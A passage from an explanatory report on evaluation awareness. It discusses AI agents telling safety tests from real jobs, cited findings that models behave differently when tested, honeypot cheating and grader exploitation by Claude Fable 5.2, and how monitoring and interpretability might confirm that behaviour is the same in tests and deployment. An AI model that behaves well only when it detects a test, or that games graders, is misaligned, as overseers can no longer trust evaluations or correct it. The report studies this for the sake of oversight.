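where $I(Z;R)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the observations reveal about the setting. A simpler limit follows from the same reasoning. If the best possible guess from what the agent observes would identify the setting only 55% of the time, the agent's attack rate can differ between tests and deployment by at most 10 percentage points. If the guess would be right 75% of the time, the limit is 50 points.

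This offers a way to make tests more trustworthy, but overseers can't easily measure what the agent can notice. They could train another model to distinguish tests from real jobs, but even if that model failed, the agent might notice a difference it had missed. Even a low limit can allow serious harm. If one real job in 1,000 contains something that never appears in tests, an agent could attack only in those jobs. Its overall attack rate would rise by 0.1 percentage points, but it would attack 1,000 times in a million jobs.

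### Evidence from current models

Current models often recognise a test and say so. They also speculate about its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can recognise tests.

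A model may suspect it is being tested without behaving differently. If it is just as suspicious during ordinary jobs, it can't use that suspicion to tell tests from real use. Overseers would need to know how often a model suspects a test in real use, and whether it acts differently when it does.

Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

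They then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Describing what the evaluation measured shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. In these tests, information about the purpose seems to have mattered more than being told that it was a test.

A small experiment with a newer model found a different pattern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task designed to offer a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs when the prompt didn't mention testing and 7% when it did. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

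The two findings may be compatible, because the sentence added in peralice's experiment said that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour, which also hinted at the purpose of the test. But the models and tasks differed too. Peralice's work took a couple of days and tried this change in only one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

The same post also reports that Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most environments of peralice's honeypot benchmark, and cheated about a third as often as the next most honest model, Opus 5.5. But it exploited a flawed scoring system in an ordinary coding task, and peralice's impression was that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. A low cheating rate on honeypots may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent will treat an accidental flaw in its test file.

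Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that tests can make a model look less safe than it is, while peralice's suggest that they can make a model look more honest than it is. Overseers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than behaviour under test.

### What would justify the step to deployment

To predict an attack rate in deployment from tests, overseers can group jobs by type, $t$, and use

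$$P(D=1 \mid \text{deployment}) = \sum_t P(D=1 \mid t, \text{test})\,P(t \mid \text{deployment})$$

Suppose the agent attacks in 1% of tests with easy bugs and 10% of tests with hard bugs. If the tests include equal numbers of each, it attacks in 5.5% of them. If 80% of real bugs are hard, the formula predicts an attack rate of 8.2%.

The formula requires coverage, meaning that the tests include every type of job that occurs in deployment. It also requires invariance, meaning that the agent is as likely to attack in a test as in a real job of the same type. If the agent attacked in 20% of real jobs with hard bugs, its true attack rate would be 16.2%, but the test results would be the same. Overseers can partly check coverage by comparing test jobs with real ones, but they can't check invariance with test data alone.

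Overseers can make invariance more likely by building tests from real jobs. For example, they could copy a customer's job, with all its files and messages, up to the moment before the agent opened the test file, and let the same model continue from there many times. The model starts with exactly the information it had in the real job, so its next action has the same probabilities. After that, the copy has to respond as the customer's systems would have, and any mistake might reveal to the model that it is being tested. The method also covers only jobs that have already happened.

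Overseers can avoid relying on invariance by monitoring the agent in deployment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal deployment among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. This works only if monitors recognise tampering when it happens, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

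Access to a model's internals gives overseers information that tests don't, because the parameters determine how the model responds to every input, including inputs that no test contains. If two agents would behave differently in deployment, their parameters or the software that runs them must differ, even if all their test results are the same. But nobody can run a large model on every possible input or read its future behaviour directly from billions of parameters.

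Researchers instead look for meaningful internal features. They might find one that tracks whether the model treats a situation as a test, change it, and see whether the attack rate changes. Unlike ordinary test results, this would be direct evidence about whether behaviour is invariant to that feature, but it depends on having found the right one. Richens and colleagues warn that a tool trained to read features from a model may need retraining when the environment changes, and that it can be unclear whether the information is in the model or in the tool. Santos-Grueiro considers showing that a feature reflects robust alignment rather than test-specific behaviour an open problem.

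If changing the feature raises the attack rate, overseers have good reason to reject invariance. If the rate stays the same, the agent may be ignoring signs of a test, or the overseers may have changed the wrong feature.
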